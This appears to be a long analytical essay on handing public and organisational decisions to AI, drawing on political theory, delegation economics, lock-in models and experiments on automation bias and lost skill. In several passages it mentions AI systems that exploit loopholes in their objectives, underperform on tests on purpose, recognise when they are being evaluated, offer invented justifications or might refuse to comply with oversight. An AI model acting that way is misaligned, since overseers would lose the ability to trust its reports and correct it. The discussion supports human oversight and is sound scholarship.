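Sætra answers the complaint that machines are opaque by noting that politicians do not understand their economists' methods either, and can judge both economists and machines by results. He adds that power cannot corrupt a machine, because it has no character. Its producers could answer for its mistakes, or a human council could direct and supervise it. His defence requires that people keep democratic control of the fundamental goals, and that they have controls and backups in case the system fails or they want to use it less. There are practical reasons for these controls and backups, since the Covid-19 pandemic made many models trained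 on normal behaviour less accurate.

This case is weakest where it separates goals from means. Voters might tell the box to prevent homelessness and also to preserve the incentive to work, but every payment scale sacrifices some of one for the other. If voters choose the scale, they are making policy again. If the box chooses it, the box is ranking their values, which Moor's limit on basic values forbids. Sætra himself insists that technical issues are political, but he responds by calling the arrangement a technocracy and still defends it.

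Judging by results also works better for governments than for the people they govern. Statistics can show that the box housed more families, but they can't show a woman whose claim it refused that the refusal was correct. Sætra's argument that no group could object to the box's rule holds only because nobody made the box. He concedes that companies build real AI, usually for profit, and that their values end up in it.

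He has since sounded more cautious. In *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, he said that every society mixes technocracy with democracy, but that people should be wary of trying to "go all out". A University of Oslo lecture summary reports his view that anyone who values human involvement in politics may need new and stronger arguments for it. One such argument could start from the complaint of the woman whose claim the box refused, because her complaint holds even if the box is nearly always right.

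### Writing, applying and revising a rule

Many of these disagreements depend on whether the machine writes a rule, applies it or revises it. Writing a rule means deciding who should get what, and why. Applying it means working out what a particular household gets under it, and revising it means changing it in light of experience.

Applying a rule is the easiest task to hand over, provided that people wrote the rule. Officials can compare the program with the law, and they need to, because programmers can transcribe the law badly, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Officials also need legal authority to use the program. In 2018 an English tax tribunal held that a notice had to come from "a real 'flesh and blood' officer", because the statute gave the task to an officer. The tribunal did not suggest that the computer had made a mistake. In 2020 Parliament changed the law to allow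 the tax authority to use computers for its officers' tasks.

A program that infers its criteria from past data is different, even if the ministry describes it as merely applying the law. Suppose officials spent twenty years quietly underpaying applicants from one district, and the ministry trains a program on their decisions. The program will probably underpay applicants from that district too, following a rule that no parliament passed. Whoever deploys it has delegated part of the writing of the law, perhaps without noticing.

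A legislature could openly use machines to draft rules. Sætra gives the example of the AI Economist, a system that designed taxes that raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulated economy. Its proposals are only advice until a legislature adopts them. But legislators must be able to explain why they adopted them, and Chesterman warns that routine human approval of computer outputs soon becomes rubber-stamping.

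Sætra sees continuous revision as an advantage of AI, since a system could keep experimenting and updating its policies. Speed limits that rise on quiet roads are a good example. Drivers can read the current limit on a sign, the effects appear quickly, and the city can restore the old limit overnight.

Letting software revise benefits is riskier. Suppose claimants lose 40 pence of support for each extra pound they earn, and parliament lets the software change this rate by up to one point a month. After three years claimants could be losing 76 pence, a rate parliament might never have accepted, though no single month's change would have been worth a debate. Parliament could prevent this by also setting a fixed ceiling, such as 45 pence. A legislature can reasonably delegate revision within a fixed range if the current rule is published and the earlier one can be restored. France's Constitutional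 Council has set limits on official decisions by algorithms that revise their own rules.

### What legislatures ask of expert agencies

Long before AI, legislatures had to delegate decisions to bodies that knew more than they did. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to United States administrative law for guidance on letting AI systems help govern AI. Congress creates agencies to handle specialised problems. These agencies have more expertise than Congress or the courts, but they may drift from their public purpose, for instance when the industry they regulate captures them. Oversight has to stop agencies from pursuing their own ends without interfering so much that it wastes their expertise. Courts have changed their view of the right balance. For forty years they deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, until the Supreme Court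 ended that practice in 2024.

Caputo draws several lessons from this experience. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must delegate explicitly on questions of major significance. He suggests that humans might similarly have to design the critical risk thresholds for AI, or at least closely supervise any AI that does so. Courts that cannot judge whether an agency's decision is correct can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than justifications invented afterwards. Agencies must also announce proposed rules and invite comment, which brings in local knowledge and makes the result more legitimate. Relying on someone else's expertise can be sensible, because a Congress that did all its agencies' work would no longer function as a representative legislature.

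In one of his applications, an AI company has to decide when a new system needs a comprehensive safety evaluation. An AI could do the technical research and propose a threshold under clear instructions, and an accountable human would accept or reject the proposal.

The rule about true reasons is the hardest to apply to AI, because an AI can produce a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its result. Caputo hopes that inspecting a model's inner workings or monitoring its written reasoning will eventually give people better assurance about its reasons than they have about those of human officials.

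Caputo's analogy also assumes obedience. When a court strikes down a rule, the agency stops enforcing it, and when Congress abolishes an agency, it shuts down. Procedural safeguards depend on this compliance, and part of the worry about advanced AI is that it might not comply. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and acknowledges that in many areas administrative law does not fit the problems of governing AI.

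### Knowledge and mandate

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing AI that would far surpass humans at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

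Suppose scientists agreed that such a system was safe, but most of the public opposed it. The public might not want a society with little work for people, or with great power in the hands of a few companies, and scientists have no special standing to overrule them on that. Similarly, the firm that calculates everyone's housing payments correctly has no right to set them. Now suppose the public was enthusiastic, but scientists were divided. Voters can accept a risk they understand, but their support can't make a system controllable. If they believe it is safe because its makers assured them it was, they resemble a patient who consents to surgery after the surgeon has misstated the odds.

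The signatories did not specify how to establish that their conditions had been met. Scientists would have to decide who counts as an expert and how much dissent a consensus can include. An opinion poll would show support but, unlike a vote in parliament, would leave nobody answerable for the decision. It is also unclear whose support counts, because a failure could harm people in countries that never voted on the project. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* argues that global rules for AI need at least a democratic minimum, and that much of the existing governance lacks properties necessary for legitimacy.

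In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, the legal scholar Brownsword suggests that each society should debate the terms of a "social licence" for smart machines, which it might refuse or later revoke. But he holds that no society may give up, even through democratic debate, the conditions that let people exist, act on their own purposes and develop as moral beings. He wants international agencies to watch over these conditions because every society depends on them.

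Both of the signatories' conditions apply before development starts. A system that people could not withdraw would bind voters who had no part in the decision. Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery applies here, because a majority can't justify taking political autonomy from the next generation by appealing to its own.

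## Models of delegation and of choices that cannot be undone

Economists have modelled how much people gain and lose by letting someone better informed decide for them, and how much they should give up to keep the chance of changing their minds. Every handover raises both problems. The models show when a handover leaves people better off, though they can't settle who has the right to hand over a public decision. They also help explain why people who keep the legal right to decide often stop using it.

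### Formal and real authority

Delegation theory starts with a principal, who has a decision to make, and an agent, who knows more about it or can find out more. The principal gains from the agent's knowledge but loses when his aims differ from hers, and checking on him takes time and money. Software fits this scheme even if it has no aims of its own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points to systems that score well by exploiting loopholes in the objective their designers gave them, without doing what the designers intended.

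Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal and an agent both try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise their own probability by working harder. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project worth B to her. If only the agent succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. She accepts his proposal because a blind choice could turn out much worse. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB.

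Suppose a hospital manager buys equipment with the help of a purchasing officer, with B = 100, α = 0.6, E = 0.3 and e = 0.5. In 30 per cent of cases she knows enough to choose for herself. In 35 per cent she approves his proposal without knowing whether it is the best one, and in the other 35 per cent neither of them knows enough and they buy nothing. Her expected gain is 51. She always has formal authority, but the officer has real authority in the cases where she approves his proposal.

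If she gives him formal authority as well, he buys his favourite whenever he knows enough, and she chooses only when he has found nothing. If both work as hard as before, her gain falls to 45. But he may now work harder, because she can no longer overrule what he finds. If his chance of success rises above 0.7 and hers stays the same, she does better by delegating. Aghion and Tirole's other reason for delegating is that people are more willing to take a job that lets them decide matters they care about.

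Neither reason applies well to software. A program searches just as thoroughly when someone may overrule it, and it needs no incentive to take the job. A vendor might put less work into a product whose advice customers ignore, but that effect is probably weaker. By Aghion and Tirole's logic, a principal therefore has little reason to give a machine formal authority.

A manager may give the agent real authority without intending to. In the model, the benefit of a little more checking is proportional to (1 − αe) × B, which is 70 in the hospital example. If the agent finds an answer 99 per cent of the time and α rises to 0.9, the benefit drops to about 11, and the manager may reasonably stop checking because her time is worth more elsewhere. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole give the example of jurors who wait for a finished thesis before getting involved and usually have to accept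 it. Overload also leads managers to check less, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run organisation always gives its managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because this leaves the subordinates room for initiative. A manager supervising software would be just as overloaded, but without that benefit. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue.

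Aghion and Tirole assume that a principal whose investigation succeeds learns everything about the projects, but a manager who investigates a program that learned its criteria from data may end up knowing little more than before. For most of the article, they also assume that the agent's favourite project does the principal some good, and they note that full delegation is a mistake if the agent could impose something very bad on her. Their principal also remains just as able to investigate, however long she has gone without doing it.

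### Delegating or asking for advice

The manager could also ask the agent what he knows and then decide for herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this with delegation and finds that the manager should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

Suppose the owner of a dam has to release some amount of water between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely to be right. Her engineer knows the right amount but always wants to release 10 more. If she asks him, he has a reason to exaggerate, and she knows it. In the standard model of strategic advice, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), an adviser in this position can credibly give only rough information. Here he can credibly tell her only whether the right amount is below or above 30, and she releases 15 or 65 accordingly.

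| Arrangement | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| The owner decides alone and always releases 50 | 29 |
| The owner decides after hearing the engineer | 18 |
| The engineer decides | 10 |

Delegation is better because a constant error of 10 does less harm than the loss of information in the conversation. If the engineer wanted to release 30 more, the owner would learn nothing useful from the engineer's advice, and would do slightly better by guessing than by delegating.

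This argument requires an adviser who adapts what he says to how the listener will use it. If a program always reports its actual estimate and the estimate is always 10 too high, the owner can subtract 10 and do better than under any arrangement in the table. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests or detected that they were being evaluated. Unlike Dessein's principal, an owner who suspects her software of this doesn't know how large the conflict of interest is, so she can't tell whether it is small enough for her to delegate.

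Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A likely reason is that an engineer who expects a veto proposes what will pass instead of what he knows to be right. The common advice that people should keep a veto over machines can still be sound, because a machine that doesn't tailor its proposals doesn't create this problem. The owner's veto then does harm only when she uses it wrongly, like Moor's drivers who interfere with a safe car. People who worry about advanced AI have extreme conflicts in mind, and in those cases Dessein's result doesn't rule out keeping a veto.

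### Limits set by the vendor

The principal in these models can change the terms on which the agent works, but a company that buys advice from a commercial AI system often can't. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation". The company delegates judgment to a system whose recommendations the vendor has already fixed through training.

Park models a system choosing between two options. The system has a default preference, and the vendor's training can move it only a limited distance from that default, as measured by a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Bringing a system that recommends one option 90 per cent of the time to an even split means moving it a distance of 0.51. From 99 per cent the distance is 1.61, and from 99.9 per cent it is 2.76. The last two systems would agree on nearly every trial run, so a buyer might think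 them equally adaptable, though the 99.9 per cent system is much harder to shift.

Park added pressures such as a crisis to 20 such choices and observed whether the model's recommendation changed. Meta's Llama became much less able to change its recommendation after alignment training, in which a vendor fine-tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. The training also changed whose interests the model put first among groups such as staff and customers.

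The comparison of Llama before and after training is good evidence about what causes the rigidity, but Park could only observe the behaviour of the commercial models. The rigidity isn't always a fault, because the same limits stop a system from recommending something dangerous. A manager can also reject the advice, so the vendor's limits bind her only if she has stopped forming her own view, which an overloaded manager in Aghion and Tirole's model has good reason to do.

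### The value of being able to go back

Aghion and Tirole also considered contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can take control back at some loss to herself, as a legislature can by impeaching a president. She does so only when she would lose more by leaving him in charge. So the loss from taking control back affects how much harm she will put up with, and it should also affect whether she delegates in the first place.

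Suppose an ambulance service is deciding whether to let a machine dispatch its crews. Compared with human dispatchers, the machine gains 10 in each period if it is sound and loses 15 if it is unsound. The probability that it is sound is 0.7. There are two periods, and everyone learns the machine's quality after the first. Without knowing its quality, the service expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 a period from using it. Once the service knows, it can use the machine if it is sound and human dispatchers if it is not, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 10 = 7 in the second period.

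| What the service does | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates now and can go back free of charge | 2.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Delegates now and can never go back | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Waits for a period while a trial reveals the quality | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The machine is the same in every row, but the service should delegate at once if it can undo its choice and wait if it can't.

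An analyst who overlooked the trial would value waiting at only 2.5, since without its results the service would delegate blindly in the second period, and would wrongly recommend the irreversible choice, worth 5. The missing 4.5 is the value of being able to act on what the trial reveals, which economists call quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 in an article about developments that destroy natural areas, and Claude Henry published a similar result that year. Both articles showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will favour irreversible choices too often.

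Most handovers can be reversed, but only at a loss. If going back lowers the service's payoff by c, delegating now is worth 9.5 − 0.3c, because there is a three in ten chance that the service will have to go back. This equals the value of waiting when c is about 8.3, and above that the service should wait. Once c passes 15, the service is locked in. It won't go back even from a machine it knows to be unsound, because going back would lower its payoff more than another period of bad dispatching would.

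With ten periods instead of two, the break-even point for waiting is still 8.3, because waiting still gives up only one period of use. But the service would now pay up to 135 to escape an unsound machine with nine periods left. A manager who expects to leave after one more period might still refuse to pay more than 15. So whether the service is locked in can depend on how far ahead its manager looks.

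The case for waiting depends heavily on how well the trial reveals the machine's quality. If people can discover that quality only by putting the machine in charge, waiting teaches them nothing and is worth 2.5, so even irrevocable delegation is better. If the trial never rejects a sound machine, it has to catch more than about 56 per cent of unsound ones before waiting beats irrevocable delegation. Waiting would also be pointless, by this calculation, if the system could recognise a trial and behave well only there, though such a system would be a reason to doubt the 0.7.

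Waiting can be irreversible too. If the machine is sound, some patients whom its faster dispatching would have saved may die in the first period. The example includes these deaths in the 10 that the service forgoes, so choosing that figure means deciding how much they matter relative to the harm an unsound machine would do. The example also assumes that the loss from going back is constant, but in practice it can grow while the machine runs, because other organisations adopt the same machine or because people forget how to do without it.

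### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist Brian Arthur, models the effect of other people's choices. In the model, people choose one after another between two technologies, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

Suppose ambulance services choose in turn between machine and human dispatch. Before counting the effect of other services' choices, city services gain 10 more from machines and rural services gain 10 more from humans. The next service to choose is always equally likely to be either kind. Each adopter adds 1 to the value of its method for everyone who chooses later, because there are more suppliers and training courses. At first every service picks the method it prefers, and the lead shifts back and forth like the difference between heads and tails in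 a series of coin tosses. But once one method is ahead by 11, its advantage in numbers outweighs the other side's preference, and every later service picks it. One method is certain to reach that lead eventually, after 121 adoptions on average, but nobody can know in advance which one.

Intervening gets more expensive the longer a government waits. When machines lead by 11, a subsidy of just over 1 will persuade the next rural service to keep human dispatchers, but when they lead by 100, it takes more than 90. The winner is not necessarily the better technology, because the loser might have improved more with more users.

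The basic model assumes that people never switch after choosing, don't consider what later adopters will do, and choose between technologies that nobody owns. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that in real markets the owner of a better technology can offer early discounts and recover the money later, and users can agree to switch together. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) distinguishes three situations that people confuse when they talk about lock-in. In the first, chance settles which of two equally good technologies wins, which harms nobody. In the second, people choose on the best evidence they have, then learn that they were wrong when switching costs more than it is worth. They have reason to regret the choice, but it was not a mistake when they made it. Only the third involves an avoidable loss, because people could have known better and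 done better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis thought this was rare, since somebody usually stands to profit from preventing it.

In the dispatch example, a service that delegated irrevocably when it could have run the trial made an avoidable mistake, but one that had no way to test the machine and ended up stuck with an unsound one was unlucky. Not every case of lock-in is therefore a failure. Whether avoidable cases are rare in practice is a question for historians.

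The argument from profit works best when both technologies have owners. Machine dispatch has a vendor who can discount it for early customers, but nobody owns human dispatching, so nobody can subsidise it now and profit later. The vendor therefore has reason to push services towards machines even when human dispatchers would be better in the long run. Nobody would profit from preserving a community's power to make its own rules either, so the loss of that power can be large without being reflected in any price.

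### A skill that fades

How hard it is to return control to people also depends on whether anyone still knows how to do the work. Suppose a dispatcher's skill is 1.0 on the day the machine takes over and fades by 15 per cent a year if she doesn't practise. She needs at least 0.6 to take over safely in an emergency.

| Years since the machine took over | No practice | Practice restores 0.045 a year | Practice restores 0.09 a year |
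|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Without practice, her skill falls below the minimum of 0.6 in the fourth year. If yearly practice restores p, her skill settles at p/0.15, so she needs a p of at least 0.09 to stay above the minimum permanently. With half that much practice, she falls below it in the sixth year.

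Whether 0.09 is a lot depends on how much skill practice restores. Suppose a full year of ordinary dispatching restores 0.15, just enough to keep an expert at 1.0. If practice works in proportion to time, the dispatcher would have to do three-fifths of her old job to restore 0.09, and the service would lose much of the benefit of the machine. Less practice would probably be enough, because the first hours restore more than the last and a simulator can present a year's emergencies in a week.

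Kuflik left open how often people must review a decision they have delegated. On these figures, a service that gives its dispatchers no practice has to review its decision within about three years, because if it first found a fault in the fifth year, the dispatchers could no longer safely take over from the machine.

The 15 per cent is invented, and the actual rate at which skills fade has to be measured in experiments. The model also treats skill as one quantity, although a dispatcher may remember the streets and forget how to handle ten calls at once. The minimum may rise as crews come to depend on routes only a computer can plan. Everyone in the model starts at 1.0, which is true only of people who did the job before the machine came, since recruits hired afterwards start close to zero. According to Acemoglu and two co-authors, in the article discussed next, Ide (2025) modelled how automating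 entry-level tasks cuts novices off from the experts they learn from, which can slow long-run growth.

### Knowledge that nobody renews

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask what happens to the knowledge of a whole community. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular context, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns something about both. She benefits from understanding her patient, but the general lesson mostly helps other doctors, so she doesn't take that benefit into account when deciding how much effort to make.

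In the model, AI gives a doctor accurate advice about the patient, which makes her own effort less worthwhile. General medical knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, and doctors who put in less effort renew less of it. With less general knowledge, understanding a particular patient also becomes less useful, so the next generation of doctors makes even less effort.

Whether this spiral stops depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by one per cent. The critical value in the model is 4. Suppose general knowledge is already very low and then falls to a quarter of that. The effort needed to maintain it falls to about a sixteenth. If the elasticity is 2, people cut their effort only to about a quarter, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. If it is 6, they cut it to about a sixty-fourth, and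 knowledge keeps falling.

Above an elasticity of 4, a community can end up with either plenty of general knowledge or none, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy collapse is the only possible outcome. Below an elasticity of 4, a community with any general knowledge always recovers, but the level it settles at falls as AI improves. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as AI eroding collective knowledge without eliminating it. That is right for any given accuracy, but the full article also proves that welfare falls towards zero in this case too as accuracy increases without limit.

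People in the model are best off with moderately accurate AI. Improving advice that is already good helps less and less, while each further loss of general knowledge hurts more as that knowledge becomes scarce. For a very large community that shares its knowledge well and has an elasticity of 5, the best accuracy is five-sixths of the level at which collapse becomes inevitable.

The model's conclusions depend on an elasticity that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate, which is one of Kallel and El Louadi's main criticisms in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026). The best evidence they find comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. The number of questions there fell by about a quarter, compared with similar platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private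 chats and company pages. They may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi think the model's central mechanism would fail if people did this systematically.

They also object to the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge, which looks vulnerable because AI already helps scientists design proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension and find that some general knowledge then survives the collapse, though the erosion continues as long as the AI's contribution can't fully replace human effort. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that the model's cohorts are identical and never overlap, and argues that including overlapping generations would change its central results about stability. Older people who still hold the knowledge could slow a collapse, but only if younger people have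 a reason to learn from them, and in the model accurate AI weakens that reason.

The model also treats the AI as an adviser. Each person still has to combine the AI's information with general knowledge, so the advice becomes useless once that knowledge is gone. If a machine instead chose a drug and gave it to a patient, the patient could recover without anyone nearby understanding the disease. Results might then stay good while people lost the ability to check them, and nobody would see the decline in decisions that the model predicts.

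How people arrange their machines may matter as well. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, uses a separate model to study AI that pools people's beliefs. In that model, replacing several specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

The Stone Center describes a policy in which a government would first suspend agentic AI until general knowledge had recovered past the tipping point, then permanently cap its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible and would rather improve how people pool and verify what they know. Pooling always helps in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues too, but its protection grows slowly: in large communities, each tenfold increase in the number of people who share knowledge adds only the same fixed amount to the AI accuracy they can tolerate. A cap would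 also require regulators to tell today's patients that their doctors are getting deliberately less accurate advice for the benefit of patients decades from now. Compulsory training would avoid that, because doctors would have to keep learning however good the advice became.

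## Experiments on supervision and lost skill

Making doctors keep up their training is worth the expense only if people who leave a task to a machine lose the ability to check it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that they do. Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits, observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail, and she thought people were badly suited to both jobs.

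An experienced operator who controls a plant by hand can move it to a new setting with a few actions. A novice overshoots, corrects too far, and makes the plant swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching the controls may perform like a novice when he takes over. He has to do so when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, and without knowing the current state of the plant well enough. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

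Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in asking operators to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do.

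She also mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators were unlikely to have. Her article draws on reasoning and other people's experiments, and it doesn't measure how often supervisors fail, as later researchers did.

### Failures that nobody notices

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a PC-based flight simulation. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant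 system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one.

Divided attention seems to explain "complacency" better than laziness, which the word suggests. People whose only task was monitoring caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Bainbridge would have predicted worse, but the sessions lasted only half an hour, the point at which she expected attention to collapse, and a night shift lasts much longer. There is also no obvious remedy, because although changing reliability kept people alert when they had other tasks, Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting a computer made to fail more often on purpose.

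The psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, compared people who had an automatic aid with people who had none. In the experiment, described in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, 80 students each spent a little over an hour on simulated flights, keeping the aircraft on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced the events and indicated which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

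| Kind of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid missed almost none of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed two in five. Skitka and her colleagues call these misses omission errors. They call it a commission error when someone follows a wrong instruction despite contrary evidence. Only one student with the aid made no commission errors, and nearly a quarter made all six. On average, these students believed the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was right 94 per cent of the time, so they weren't following it out of a belief that it was infallible.

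Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the gap between the two groups as cause for alarm about cockpit design, but the students with the aid did better overall. The aid raised their success rate by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on the others. On these figures, people who rely on an aid as much as these students did would do better without it only if it were wrong more than about one time in five. This calculation treats every event as equally important. An aid that tends to fail in unusual situations could be harmful at a much lower error rate if those situations are also the dangerous ones.

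### Warnings, partners and experience

Skitka's group tested whether a second person or a reminder would help people catch a machine's errors. Of the 144 students in the experiment, 48 worked alone, as in the earlier experiment, and 96 worked in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third set about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

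Adding a second person made no significant difference, and neither did the reminder. On average, people missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. If partners had missed events independently at that rate, a pair would have missed only about 0.6. The partners therefore can't have acted as independent checks, perhaps because the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, or because each trusted the other to look. Students who were taught about the two errors made 2.6 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.8 for those told only that they could check. The teaching did not reduce omission errors, possibly because it is easier to doubt an instruction than to notice that one is missing.

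Experience doesn't reliably protect people either. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate in reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the system. Among pilots, by contrast, Mosier and colleagues found that the more experienced were more prone to omission errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in experts or novices. They do seem unable to eliminate it, but Skitka's students made about a third fewer commission errors after learning about them, and a reduction like that would be worthwhile in a hospital.

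In the experiment with 80 students, those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and the students filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have described what they had just done. If feeling less responsible does cause errors, a company that presents its software as taking a burden off its staff may be making them worse at checking it.

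### Pilots without their computers

The other half of Bainbridge's argument is that people forget skills they don't use. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of where they were, and recognising abnormal situations. Airline pilots today, by contrast, keep flying but leave much of the work to computers.

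Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, used a full simulator to test 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. The researchers switched off one kind of automation after another and graded the pilots' performance. Handling held up reasonably well. The pilots made few serious errors when flying with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls, though only two of them ever practised this way. They found it harder to navigate without the flight management computer, which follows the planned route for them. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one completed the route without an error of this sort.

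The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures, and the pilots found it easier to notice a fault than to work out what to do about it. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 looked at the other altimeters in the cockpit. The other five all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set off the warning four times or more.

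Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 per cent of the time without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and took longer to sort out the false airspeed. The researchers suggest that pilots can keep their mental skills by closely following what the computer does, and lose them if they set it and stop paying attention. That is plausible, but the data would also fit some pilots being less attentive in everything they do.

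Nobody had tested these 16 pilots when they were new to the job, and the experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had kept navigating by hand, so it isn't certain that automation caused the errors. Still, the results are what one would expect from Mengelkoch's experiment. They also support the doubt about treating a dispatcher's skill as one quantity, since a dispatcher who still works the radio fluently might reassure her managers even though she has forgotten how to plan a route.

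Practice may not help. Pilots who said they rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better on the three failures than pilots who didn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and that what pilots learn doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Bainbridge had similarly argued that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies.

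### Learning with the machine present

All of Casner's pilots had learned to navigate by hand before they stopped. People who start with the machine may never learn at all, a problem that The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes from deskilling. Several recent experiments have tested this by letting people learn with generative AI and then taking it away.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a version that drew on input from teachers and gave hints without revealing the answer. A third had only their usual materials, such as the textbook. All three groups then sat a test without AI.

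| Group | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 per cent better | 17 per cent worse |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127 per cent better | About the same |

In the practice work alone, both AI groups seemed far ahead. Bastani and colleagues say that pupils with the ordinary chatbot used it as a "crutch". The hints given to the other group removed most of the harm, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that these pupils scored no better on the test than those who had practised alone. Their large lead in practice came from the help they were getting.

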